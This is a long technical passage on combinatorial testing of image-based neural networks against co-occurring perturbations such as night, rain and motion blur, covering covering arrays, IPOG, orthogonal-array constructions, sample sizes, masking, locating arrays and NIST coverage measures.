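# Combinatorial coverage of co-occurring perturbations in neural network testing

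## Perturbation families, severity levels and their combinations

A neural network that reads images from a car's camera has to cope with night, rain and motion blur, often all at once. Engineers usually test it against each of these separately. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, covers them together. There are far more possible combinations than anyone can test, so the tester chooses a short list in which every pair (or triple) of settings appears at least once.

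Night, rain and blur have physical reasons to coincide. A camera needs more light at night, so its shutter stays open longer, and a longer exposure smears whatever moves. Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, a collection of driving clips with artificial image damage, reports a shutter time of 1/40 of a second for night recordings and faster ones by day, and names low light with motion blur as a pair that real cameras suffer simultaneously. It does not follow that a network which survives each change alone will survive the pair. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, a framework for testing networks against several changes at a time, give the example of a lane detector that behaves correctly in fog and correctly under motion blur, and fails when both are present. (This is an illustration, not a measurement.)

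### Families, levels and configurations

A *perturbation family* is one type of change to the input, such as rain, darkening or motion blur, with its own scale of strength. Testers divide this scale into a few steps, called *severity levels*, with level 0 meaning that the perturbation is absent. Whoever writes the code decides what each level means physically. In *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects in photographs, levels 1 to 5 of motion blur apply a horizontal filter 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 pixels wide, and the five levels of JPEG compression are quality settings from 70 down to 20.

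Level numbers rank the strength of perturbations within one family but are not comparable across families. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, has 23 families at three levels. Defocus of the far part of the scene degraded the average result by about 18% at the lightest level and 182% at the strongest, while several other families showed much smaller differences between levels. A combination such as "rain 3, blur 3" therefore does not describe two equally strong changes.

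The boundaries between perturbation families are also a choice. Sayem's rain combines streaks with a mild blur, and Aher's "low light" darkens the image and amplifies sensor noise. A tester who combines that low light with a separate noise family adds noise twice.

A *configuration* fixes one severity level for every family, for example (night 3, rain 2, blur 0). Families with a level above 0 are the *active perturbations*, and their number is the *order* of the configuration, here two. Arif and colleagues write a configuration as a list of levels $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$ and give each one a *robustness score*:

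$$r_\sigma = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbf{1}\left[M(\pi_\sigma(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

Here $D$ is the test set, $x_i$ is an unmodified image from it (a *seed image*) with correct label $y_i$, $\pi_\sigma$ is the change that the configuration prescribes, and $M$ is the network. The bracket is 1 if the network's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the score is the share of images that the network gets right under $\sigma$. When every level is 0, the score is the network's ordinary accuracy, which differs between networks. Among those that Arif and colleagues tested, a traffic-sign classifier starts at 97.6% and an object detector for driving scenes at 82.2%, so a score of 0.75 under rain would be a much larger drop for the classifier.

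### Why the perturbed images need no new labels

The formula compares the network's answer on the changed image with the label of the seed image, so nobody relabels the changed image. This is valid if the change preserves the right answer, as when rain is added to an image of a stop sign.

Software testers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*, meaning a known relation between the correct outputs for two related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the idea for ordinary programs whose answers are hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a road network. On a large map, it is difficult to verify that the path is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so the tester can swap the end points, run the program again and compare the results.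 Chen and colleagues planted an error in a small program of this kind, which returned a plausible distance of 34 for one query. A tester could expose the error without knowing the true distance by running the swapped query and two queries by way of an intermediate point.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) carried the idea over to self-driving cars with a tool called DeepTest. Their networks output a steering angle, and the angle should hardly change if someone adds fog to the picture. "Hardly" is where the work lies, because a road scene has no single correct angle and a strict demand for equality would raise many false alarms. They therefore allowed an error on the changed image of up to some multiple of the network's usual error:

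$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

In this inequality, $\hat\theta_i$ is the human label for the seed image, $\theta_{ti}$ is the angle the network predicts for the changed image, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the mean squared error on the unmodified images. With a small $\lambda$ the test raises false alarms, and with a large one it misses real errors.

The relation also holds only within a limited range of changes. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees may well change the correct steering angle, and Tian and colleagues reported errors only for changes, such as small rotations, rain and fog, where the correct angle should stay near the original label. Strength matters as well, because enough darkening makes a sign unreadable, and several changes together can do so even when none of them does alone.

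Testers can use a metamorphic relation when they have no labels. Aher's clips come without boxes around the cars and pedestrians, so testers cannot compute a detector's robustness score from them directly. But each damaged clip lines up pixel for pixel with its clean original, so a tester can compare what the detector finds in the two. This measures consistency, not correctness, so a detector that misses the same pedestrian in both clips would pass.

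### One change after another

To apply several perturbations to one image, the software applies each one to the result of the last, so the order can change the outcome. For example, Tian and colleagues implement brightness as adding a constant $\beta$ to each pixel value $x$, and contrast as multiplying each pixel value by a constant $\alpha$. Applying brightness first gives $\alpha(x+\beta) = \alpha x + \alpha\beta$, while applying contrast first gives $\alpha x + \beta$. At the top of their ranges, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 100$, a dark pixel of value 20 becomes 360 if brightness comes first, which an ordinary image format cuts off at 255 (white). If contrast comes first, the pixel becomes 160, a medium grey.

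Physics suggests an order for applying some combinations of perturbations, but not others. Rain falls in front of the lens, blur arises during the exposure, and compression happens after the sensor has captured the image, so a simulation would sensibly apply them in that order.

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on six single changes (contrast, blur, speckle-like noise, colour inversion, a quarter turn and a swirl). They then tested the classifiers on combinations of these changes, treating each order of application as a separate test. They tested all 30 ordered pairs and sampled 30 of the 720 possible orderings of all six changes.

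Some evidence suggests that the order in which perturbations are applied affects a network's output as well as the pixel values. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, that combined a change such as a hue shift or rotation with tiny changes to individual pixels. Most of the comparison networks failed more often when the hue shift or rotation came first. These changes were attacks whose settings were tuned to fool the network, so the result is only indirect evidence about rain and blur.

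Arif and colleagues calculate how the order of perturbations affects the number of tests for three families with six levels each (0 to 5). If order is ignored, there are $6^3 = 216$ configurations. One leaves the image unchanged, 15 have one active perturbation (three families, five levels above 0), 75 have two (three pairs of families, 25 combinations of levels each), and 125 have all three. Two active perturbations can be applied in two orders and three in six, so counting each order separately gives $1 + 15 + 2\times75 + 6\times125 = 916$ tests.

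| Active perturbations | Configurations | Sequences for each | Ordered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 75 | 2 | 150 |
| 3 | 125 | 6 | 750 |
| Total | 216 | | 916 |

Each test runs the whole test set through the network. With 10,000 images, 216 configurations require 2.16 million runs, and 916 require more than four times as many. Arif and colleagues use the 216 in their experiments, which is a sensible way to save computation, but each score then holds for the order in which the code applies the perturbations and perhaps for no other. More than half of the 216 have all three perturbations active, so a tester who stops at single perturbations or pairs leaves most of the configurations untested.

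### Benchmarks that change one thing at a time

Most robustness benchmarks apply only one perturbation at a time. Their template is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by corrupting the ImageNet validation images in 15 ways (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) at five severity levels each. This gives 75 conditions, all of order one. If the 15 families could combine freely, with each either absent or at one of its five levels, there would be $6^{15}$ configurations, about 470 billion.

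To compute the benchmark's summary score, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors over the five severity levels of each family, divide the total by that of an older network, AlexNet, on the same images, and average the 15 ratios. The division adjusts for differences in difficulty between families; fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The score does not measure the effect of combining two families. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that they saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with added noise also has slight compression.

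Recent datasets still apply perturbations one at a time. Aher's collection of May 2026 applies 12 types of damage at five levels to 10 driving clips, which makes 600 damaged clips, each with "exactly one active corruption type". Sayem's benchmark consists of 40 single conditions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) makes four variants of every clean image, one each for glare, fog, motion blur and an obstructed lens. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) applies motion blur, low light and occlusion separately to street scenes, each at three levels, which makes nine variants per image. Combining these three families, with each either absent or at one of its three levels, would make 64 configurations, including the clean image.

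Applying one perturbation at a time isolates its effect. If the score drops when only blur has changed, blur caused the drop. Aher names the lack of combined perturbations as a limitation and points users to the generation scripts, which they can use to build combinations themselves.

Three of Aher's ten clean clips of real footage come from night drives, so adding motion blur to one of them combines darkness and blur, although the metadata record only one type of damage. Comparing the effect of blur on the night and day clips would be weak evidence of how darkness and blur combine, because there are only three night clips, they show different streets from the day clips, and all of them are urban and cloudy. Aher also ran a baseline network that rates the condition of the image from 0 to 1, and one undamaged night clip scored 0.149, lower than many clips with artificial damage. A seed image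 at level 0 may therefore already be hard, since level 0 means only that the tester added nothing.

### Two meanings of "interaction"

Software testers and statisticians both study interactions, and they mean different things by the word.

In testing, an interaction is a combination of settings, and testers look for combinations that trigger a fault. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) uses the word in this sense when it describes the aim as trying every interaction of a given number of factors at least once. An *interaction failure* is a failure that appears only when two or more particular settings coincide. For example, a network may get an image right when it is only darkened or only blurred, but wrong when it is both.

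The *interaction effect* is the difference between the measured joint effect of perturbations and the joint effect predicted from their single effects. One common prediction multiplies the single scores, assuming that the perturbations act independently. Arif and colleagues give the example of two single changes with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, which predict a score of 0.72 for the pair. The size of the interaction effect depends on which prediction the analyst chooses.

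Interaction effects and interaction failures can each occur without the other. Take 100 images that a network classifies correctly. Suppose it fails on 20 of them under blur alone, and on 10 of those 20 under darkness alone. If it fails on 28 images under both changes, the joint score is 0.72, which equals the predicted 0.80 × 0.90, so the interaction effect is zero. But at least 8 of those images fail only under the combination, and a tester would count each as an interaction failure. If the combination instead causes failures on only the 20 images that fail under blur alone, the joint score is 0.80. This is 0.08 above the prediction, so there is an interaction effect but no interaction failure.

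The difference matters for the choice of method, because the covering arrays testers use derive from the orthogonal arrays of statistics but lack their balance. The statistician C. R. Rao developed the orthogonal array, a table of experimental runs, in the 1940s. *A New Approach to Speed up Combinatorial Search Strategies* (2019) explains that every combination of a given number of settings occurs equally often in an orthogonal array, whereas a covering array needs each combination only once or more. *Covering arrays on graphs* describes covering arrays as a relaxation of orthogonal arrays, which let an experimenter estimate the effect of each factor independently of the rest. The relaxation is useful because no orthogonal array exists for many numbers of factors and levels, but it gives up the balance that made those estimates possible. In a covering array for the driving camera, night 3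 with blur 2 may occur in just one configuration, and that configuration may also include rain at 4. A low score there is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how much of the effect comes from the pair and how much from the rain. The array may also contain no test of night 3 alone or blur 2 alone from which to predict the joint score.

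## How covering arrays choose the tests, and how the cost grows

A covering array is a table with one column for each perturbation family and one row for each configuration to test. Its requirements depend on the number of families $k$, the number of levels per family $v$ (counting level 0), and the *strength* $t$. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, gives the standard definition, which requires every one of the $v^t$ possible combinations of levels in any $t$ columns to appear in at least one row. At strength 2, the table contains every pair of levels from every two families, and at strength 3, every triple from every three families. Colbourn writes $\mathrm{CAN}(t,k,v)$ for the smallest number of rows that meets this requirement.

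Suppose night, rain and blur can each be off (0) or on (1), which makes eight configurations. *IPOG* (Lei, Kacker and colleagues, 2007) gives an example of four tests that cover every pair of settings: 000, 011, 101 and 110. The first two digits take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11, as do the first and third, and the second and third. No shorter list could cover every pair, because two on/off perturbations already have four combinations.

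None of these four tests switches on all three families. The other four configurations, 111, 100, 010 and 001, also contain every pair, and 111 switches on all three families. A network that fails only when darkness, rain and blur occur together would pass all of the first four tests but fail 111. Both lists have strength 2, so a tester who asks for all pairs may get either.

### Building an array one family at a time

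Checking that a list of tests contains every pair is easy, but finding a short list that does is harder. Lei and colleagues' algorithm, IPOG (In-Parameter-Order-General), builds the table of tests column by column. ACTS, a free tool from the US standards institute NIST, generates covering arrays using IPOG, according to *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing* (2019).

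In this example, the strength is 2, night and rain have two levels each, and blur has three (0, 1 and 2). IPOG starts with as many families as the strength, here night and rain, and lists all their combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11). It then adds blur, which creates twelve more pairs of levels to cover, six with night and six with rain.

In the next step, *horizontal growth*, the algorithm gives each existing row the blur level that adds the most new pairs. Ties go to the lowest level in this example. Row 00 gets blur 0, which adds two pairs. For row 01, blur 0 would add only one, because night 0 with blur 0 has already occurred, so the row gets blur 1, which adds two. Row 10 gets blur 1 for the same reason, and row 11 gets blur 0. The table now contains eight of the twelve pairs.

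The four missing pairs all involve blur 2, and *vertical growth* covers them one at a time. It adds one row for night 0 with blur 2 and another for night 1 with blur 2, leaving rain blank in both. It then covers rain 0 with blur 2 and rain 1 with blur 2 by filling in the two blanks.

| Test | Night | Rain | Blur | Step that completed the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | horizontal growth |
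| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | horizontal growth |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | horizontal growth |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | horizontal growth |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | vertical growth |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | vertical growth |

Exhaustive testing would take twelve tests. Six is the minimum, because rain and blur alone have six combinations. With a fourth family, the algorithm would repeat both kinds of growth on this table.

IPOG chooses the best option at each step without looking ahead, so its tables are often longer than necessary. Lei and colleagues give an example at strength 3 with three on/off parameters and one three-valued parameter. Their table has 14 tests, although the three largest parameters have only 12 combinations. But the algorithm accepts any number of families and levels, and always produces the same table from the same input. Later versions also accept constraints, which are rules that exclude impossible combinations.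 *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) searches for the shortest tables that satisfy such rules.

To use ACTS, a tester writes a text file that names the parameters and their values, and sets the strength when starting the program. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) do this in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* for software that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 possible platforms, but ten tests cover every pair of components.

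### How the number of tests grows

Testing every combination takes $v^k$ configurations, so each additional family multiplies the number of configurations by $v$. A covering array needs at least $v^t$ rows because any $t$ columns must contain that many combinations. This lower bound does not depend on the number of families, $k$, but the number of rows actually needed grows logarithmically with $k$ when $t$ and $v$ are fixed.

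For on/off families at strength 2, mathematicians know the exact answer. Colbourn credits it to Kleitman and Spencer and, independently, to Katona. The largest number of families that $N$ tests can serve is

$$k = \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

where the brackets around $N/2$ mean rounding up. Four tests serve three families, five serve four, six serve ten, and ten serve 126.

The construction behind the formula switches every family off in the first test and switches each one on in exactly $\lceil N/2 \rceil$ of the remaining $N-1$ tests, using a different set of tests for each family. Any two families then appear in all four on/off combinations. Both are off in the first test. Both are on in at least one other test, because two sets of $\lceil N/2 \rceil$ tests chosen from $N-1$ must overlap. Each is also on in some test where the other is off, because the two sets are the same size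 but different. The number of possible sets roughly doubles with each extra test, so the number of tests needed grows only logarithmically with the number of families.

For other strengths and numbers of levels, the usual argument fills a table at random. One row contains a particular $t$-way combination with probability $v^{-t}$, so the expected number of combinations missing from $N$ rows is

$$\binom{k}{t}\, v^t \left(1 - v^{-t}\right)^N$$

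If this number is below one, at least one table of that size must cover every combination. Solving for $N$ gives about $v^t \ln\!\left[\binom{k}{t} v^t\right]$ rows, which grows with $\log k$ for fixed $t$ and $v$. *A Semi-Random Construction of Small Covering Arrays* (2017) credits the general bound of this kind to Godbole, Skipper and Sunley. The argument proves that a table exists but does not produce one, and good constructions give much shorter tables. Kuhn and colleagues simplify the bound to the rule of thumb that the number of tests is proportional to $v^t \log k$.

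The sizes that Lei and colleagues measured for IPOG follow the rule. At strength 4 and five levels, going from 5 to 15 families raises the number of tests from 784 to 2,497, about threefold, while the number of possible configurations grows almost ten-million-fold. Levels cost far more. With ten families at strength 4, doubling the levels from five to ten takes the table from 1,843 tests to 28,985, close to the factor of $2^4 = 16$ that the rule predicts. Strength is expensive too:

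| Strength (ten families, five levels) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from IPOG | 48 | 308 | 1,843 | 10,119 | 50,920 |

Each increase of one in strength makes the table five or six times as large. A tester can therefore cover many families at a low strength, but covering many levels at a high strength takes too many tests. Testers mostly use strength 2 or 3, and they justify this with records of software failures, which usually required only a few settings to coincide.

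### Six families at five levels

Adding fog, sensor noise and compression to night, rain and blur makes six families. If each has four strengths besides level 0, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ configurations. Covering every pair of levels from any two families takes at least $5^2 = 25$ tests, and in this case a table of 25 tests is enough.

Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, use a construction that works whenever $v$ is a prime number or a power of one, for up to $v+1$ families and strengths up to $v$. For pairs at five levels, choose two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 4 and write the row

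$$(a,\; a+b,\; a+2b,\; a+3b,\; a+4b,\; b)$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The first five entries are points on a straight line that starts at $a$ and has slope $b$, and the sixth is the slope itself. Two points fix a line, and so do one point and the slope. Any two columns therefore determine $a$ and $b$, which means that every pair of levels appears in exactly one row. There are 25 choices of $a$ and $b$, and they give this table, with the digits in the order night, rain, blur, fog, noise, compression:

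| | $a=0$ | $a=1$ | $a=2$ | $a=3$ | $a=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0$ | 000000 | 111110 | 222220 | 333330 | 444440 |
| $b=1$ | 012341 | 123401 | 234011 | 340121 | 401231 |
| $b=2$ | 024132 | 130242 | 241302 | 302412 | 413022 |
| $b=3$ | 031423 | 142033 | 203143 | 314203 | 420313 |
| $b=4$ | 043214 | 104324 | 210434 | 321044 | 432104 |

For triples, the line becomes a parabola, $a + bx + cx^2$, with $c$ in the last column, and the table has 125 rows. For four-way combinations, a cubic gives 625 rows. All three tables are orthogonal arrays as well as covering arrays, since every combination appears equally often. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) traces this family of arrays to work by Bush in 1952 and gives the same dimensions, $v+1$ columns and $v^t$ rows.

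IPOG does not find these orthogonal arrays. For six families with five levels each at strength 4, Lei and colleagues report that it produces 1,064 tests, 70% more than the 625 in the algebraic construction. It is therefore worth checking whether an orthogonal array fits the problem before running a general tool.

### A seventh family or a sixth level

A table with 25 rows can have at most six columns. In each column, any given row shares its level with four other rows. No other row can match it in two columns, because the 25 rows must cover 25 pairs of levels in those columns, so each pair appears exactly once. The four matching rows are therefore different for each column, and the 24 other rows allow at most six columns. A published computer classification, SBA Research's *N = 25, t = 2, v = 5*, also stops at six columns.

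The seventh family adds few tests, though. For pairs, Colbourn describes a method that shifts a single well-chosen row and adds constants to it. For seven families at five levels, this method produces 29 rows. Colbourn and colleagues found a table of 180 rows for triples and one of 910 rows for four-way combinations.

A sixth level is worse, because the line construction doesn't work for six levels. It needs an arithmetic in which every number except zero has an inverse, which exists only when the number of levels is a power of a prime. For pairs, a tester can instead start from the table for seven levels, which has 49 rows and handles up to eight families, and remove a level. Colbourn and colleagues prove that at least two rows are then no longer needed, so 47 are enough, compared with a minimum of 36.

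| | All configurations | Pairs | Triples | Four-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six families, five levels | 15,625 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| Seven families, five levels | 78,125 | at most 29 | at most 180 | at most 910 |
| Six families, six levels | 46,656 | at most 47 | at most 258 | at most 1,656 |

(The entries marked "at most" are sizes of tables that exist. Shorter ones may too.)

The six-level case matters in practice because benchmarks modelled on ImageNet-C have five severities plus level 0. Leaving out one severity reduces the pair test to 25 rows.

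The number of tests also depends on the tool. For six families at strength 4, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array with 2,165 rows, built by a variant of IPOG. That is about 30% more than the 1,656 rows that Colbourn and colleagues report. For many years Colbourn maintained public tables of the smallest known sizes. According to Grömping, these disappeared in 2025, after he retired and his university redesigned its website. She keeps a copy and is writing software that builds many of the arrays. NIST still offers arrays in its *Covering Array Library* (2016) for problems where all variables have the same number of values.

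### Random configurations as a baseline

A tester could also skip the mathematics and draw configurations at random. A random configuration contains a given pair of levels, say night 3 with blur 2, with probability 1/25. The chance that the pair appears at least once among $N$ random configurations is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{24}{25}\right)^N$$

This is about 64% for 25 configurations and about 98% for 100.

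Six families at five levels each have 375 pairs to cover (15 pairs of families, with 25 combinations of levels each). A random set of 25 configurations would miss about 135 of them, and a set of 100 would miss about six. The expected number of missing pairs falls below one at 146 configurations, and a 95% chance of missing none requires roughly 220. Random sampling therefore needs four times as many configurations as the array to cover about 98% of the pairs, and nearly nine times as many to have a 95% chance of covering them all.

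Kuhn and colleagues give a similar comparison for ten parameters with four values each. A covering array contains all triples in 151 tests, while random generation needs over 900. With that many random tests, covering every triple is nearly certain. By the formula for missing combinations, about 570 random tests would already bring the expected number of missing triples below one.

A covering array has less advantage over random testing when a fault involves more factors than the array's strength. The 25-row table, which has strength 2, contains 500 of the 2,500 triples, or 20%, because no two of its rows share more than one level. Twenty-five random configurations contain about 18%, so a tester who worries mainly about triples gains little by using the table instead.

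Random sampling also lets the tester stop at any point, whereas half a covering array doesn't guarantee that every pair is covered. The average score over random configurations is an unbiased estimate of the average over all 15,625. Someone who wants to know how the network does on a typical combination, and does not mind missing a few pairs, may reasonably prefer random sampling.

### How many images each configuration requires

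Software testers often run each row of a covering array once and record whether the program passed. A network may read one image correctly and another wrongly under the same rain and blur, so a single image says little about a configuration. To estimate a robustness score, the tester needs a sample. For a margin of three percentage points either way at 95% confidence, the standard formula gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}070$$

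The two factors of 0.5 come from the worst case, a true score of 50%. If the true score is 90%, about 385 images are enough. A margin of one point needs nine times as many images as a margin of three.

The table below uses 1,070 images per configuration, and its last column assumes a network that processes 100 images a second.

| Test set (six families, five levels) | Configurations | Network runs | Time |
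|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 25 | 26,750 | 4.5 minutes |
| Every triple | 125 | 133,750 | 22 minutes |
| Every four-way combination | 625 | 668,750 | 1.9 hours |
| Everything | 15,625 | 16.7 million | 46 hours |

At that speed, a tester could run all the configurations over a weekend and would not need a covering array. Covering arrays become useful when the system is slower or there are more families. If a large model takes a second per image, running the complete set takes more than six months, while covering all pairs takes seven and a half hours. With ten families at five levels, testing even the fast network on all 9.8 million configurations would take over three years, while the 48 rows that IPOG produces for pairs would take less than ten minutes.

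Sampling error also makes the results harder to interpret. With 25 rows, one or two of the 95% intervals will probably miss the true score, and with 625 rows about thirty will. An interaction effect is less certain than a single score because it combines several scores. If the analyst predicts the joint score by adding the two separate losses, the effect depends on four scores (clean, each perturbation alone, and both together). When each score has a margin of error of three points and comes from a different set of images, the effect has a margin of six. Using the same seed images throughout usually narrows this margin, since an image that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others.

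A tester who only wants to find failures needs fewer images. If a combination makes the network fail on 1% of images, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But a network that already makes mistakes on clean images will fail on some of the 300 anyway, so the tester has to check whether each failing image passes without the perturbations.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

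In the 25-row table every family is at level 0 in five rows and active in the other twenty. The average row therefore has $6 \times 0.8 = 4.8$ active perturbations. In fact one row is the clean image and each of the other 24 has exactly five active. The table contains every pair of levels, but no row shows a pair by itself. (Swapping two level numbers within a column, say rain 0 with rain 3, gives a different and equally valid table. The average of 4.8 stays the same.)

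Night 3 with blur 2 occurs only in row 302412, together with fog 4, noise 1 and compression 2. The row contains fifteen pairs of levels, ten of them between active perturbations, and none of the fifteen occurs in any other row. If this row scores badly and the others score well, the tester cannot tell from the results which pair is responsible. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) notes that covering arrays generally have this limitation.

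The balance of an orthogonal array lets an analyst estimate the effect of each rain level separately, but a 25-row array is too small to also estimate the effects of pairs. Six families with four non-zero levels each have 24 single effects, and 25 rows can support only 24 estimates besides the overall average. Grömping calls such an array saturated. The strength-4 table has 625 rows, which is enough to estimate the 24 single effects and 240 pair effects, provided that the combined effects of three or more families are negligible.

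Another approach is to require each pair to appear in $\lambda$ different rows, so that it has different company each time. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) quotes a bound on the size of such tables:

$$O\!\left(v^t\, t \log k + v^t \lambda \log\log k\right)$$

Here the extra appearances multiply only $\log\log k$, which grows very slowly, so they add relatively few rows when the number of families is very large. With six families the increase is substantial, because any two families have 25 combinations, and showing each of them $\lambda$ times takes at least $25\lambda$ rows.

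### Masking

Masking occurs when one cause of failure hides another in the same test. Suppose fog 4 alone is enough to make the network fail. All five rows with fog 4 then fail, whatever else they contain. Each of these rows holds ten pairs among the other five families, so the tester learns nothing about 50 pairs that don't involve fog, such as night 3 with blur 2, even though a coverage count would include them.

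The problem is worse if several families are harmful at full strength. Suppose that level 4 of any family is enough to make the network fail. Of the 25 rows, 21 contain a 4. The other four rows, 000000, 111110, 222220 and 333330, contain only a quarter of the pairs that do not involve a level 4. The remaining three quarters appear only in rows that would fail even without them.

The simplest precaution is to run the single perturbations first. For six families at four strengths, this adds a modest 24 configurations, about as many as the pair table. The tester can then lower or remove any level that breaks the network by itself and build the array from what remains. This removes the most common kind of masking, but it doesn't help when two perturbations are harmful only in combination and hide another problem.

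### Locating and detecting arrays

Colbourn and McClary proposed arrays that identify the faulty combination as well as reveal that there is one. A *locating array* ensures that two different sets of faulty combinations never cause exactly the same tests to fail. In the notation of *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (2021), $\rho_A(T)$ is the set of rows of array $A$ that contain the combination $T$, and $\rho_A(\mathcal{T})$ is the set of rows that contain at least one member of a set $\mathcal{T}$. For sets of the permitted size, the condition is

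$$\rho_A(\mathcal{T}_1) = \rho_A(\mathcal{T}_2) \iff \mathcal{T}_1 = \mathcal{T}_2$$

A *detecting array* meets a stricter condition:

$$\rho_A(T) \subseteq \rho_A(\mathcal{T}) \iff T \in \mathcal{T}$$

Every harmless combination appears in at least one test that contains no faulty combination. The tester can therefore rule out every combination that occurs in a passing test, and those that remain are faulty.

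Suppose the three families are night, rain and blur, each off (0) or on (1), and the four tests are 000, 011, 101 and 110, with the digits in that order. If only 110 fails, the cause could be night on with rain on, night on with blur off, or rain on with blur off, because each of these pairs appears only in that test.

The six tests 100, 010, 001, 110, 101 and 011 form a locating array for one faulty pair. If only 110 fails, the faulty pair is night with rain. If 100 and 110 both fail, the faulty pair is night on with blur off, the only pair that occurs in both tests. This reasoning assumes there is only one faulty pair. Without that assumption, eliminating every pair that occurs in a passing test would leave three candidates when 100 and 110 fail. Running all eight configurations leaves one, so the complete set is a detecting array for one faulty pair. The covering array used four tests,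 the locating array six, and the detecting array all eight.

Much of the theory is missing for larger problems. *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* notes that the smallest locating and detecting arrays are not known even for a single faulty level of a single factor. *Using simulated annealing for locating array construction* (2019) is limited to arrays that identify at most one faulty combination, on the grounds that this case is of most interest in practice.

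Its method also assumes that a test fails if it contains at least one failure-triggering combination and otherwise passes, which fits ordinary programs better than networks. A robustness score has no natural pass mark, so the tester has to set a threshold, and a row whose true score is close to it may be misclassified by chance. One such error can rule out the combination that actually triggers failures, because the method rules out every combination in a passing test. Scores can also fall gradually. If five mild perturbations each lower the score by six points, the row loses thirty points and fails, although no pair in it is responsible, and the array will then identify the wrong pair or none. For networks, locating arrays seem most useful for producing a short list of possible causes, which the tester then checks directly.

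### Testing pairs in isolation

The direct check is to switch on two families and leave the rest at 0. With $m$ non-zero levels per family, all such tests together number

$$\binom{k}{2} m^2$$

With six families and four non-zero levels each, testing every pair of perturbations from different families on its own takes $15 \times 16 = 240$ configurations, compared with 25 in the covering array. That is about 257,000 network runs instead of 27,000. Adding the 24 single perturbations and the clean image brings the total to 265 configurations and lets the tester calculate the interaction effect of every pair directly.

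The number of isolated pairs grows with the square of the number of families. Ten families have 720 isolated pairs, whereas IPOG covers the same pairs in 48 rows. Results from isolated pairs are easy to interpret because no third perturbation can mask the pair, and an image with two changes is more likely to keep its correct label than one with five. However, isolated pairs never combine three perturbations, so a failure that requires three will go unnoticed.

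A tester can also use the two designs in sequence, running the 25 rows first and then testing the pairs in isolation only for the rows that fail. Each of the 24 perturbed rows in the table contains ten pairs of active perturbations, and $24 \times 10 = 240$, so every isolated pair belongs to exactly one row and each failed row adds ten configurations. The total is 55 configurations if three rows fail and 265 if all 24 fail, in which case the array saves no configurations. The saving depends on most rows passing, which may require fairly mild severity levels because each row has five active perturbations.

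The sequence can miss a harmful pair if another perturbation in the same row offsets the damage, as added brightness might offset darkness. Sometimes a row fails even though all ten of its pairs pass in isolation. The cause must then involve three or more perturbations, either because that specific combination is harmful or because their damage accumulates. Switching off the active families one at a time to narrow down the cause takes only five more configurations.

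## What a coverage figure counts, and which combinations are valid

A team that tests driving software often has a collection of perturbed images and wants to know which combinations it contains before making more. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012), a NIST report, defines measures that work for any list of tests, whatever their source or purpose. The tester needs only a table with the level of every family in each test, and can compute the figures without running the network.

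The measures come from work on spacecraft software with 82 settings. Engineers had written more than 7,000 tests of normal operation, faults and performance, without planning for combinations. Even so, the tests contained every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of settings.

### Total coverage, simple coverage and completeness

*Total t-way coverage* is the number of t-way combinations that occur in at least one test, divided by the number that could occur. With $k$ families at $v$ levels each, the denominator is $\binom{k}{t}v^t$.

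Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the measures with four on/off variables, which could represent night, rain, blur and fog. The four tests are 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111, with one digit for each variable in that order. The four variables form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 24 combinations to cover.

| Pair of families | Combinations that occur | Share |
|---|---|---|
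| Night, rain | 00, 01, 10 | 75% |
| Night, blur | 00, 01, 10 | 75% |
| Night, fog | 00, 01, 11 | 75% |
| Rain, blur | 00, 11 | 50% |
| Rain, fog | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 100% |
| Blur, fog | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 100% |

The tests contain 19 of the 24 combinations, so total two-way coverage is 79%.

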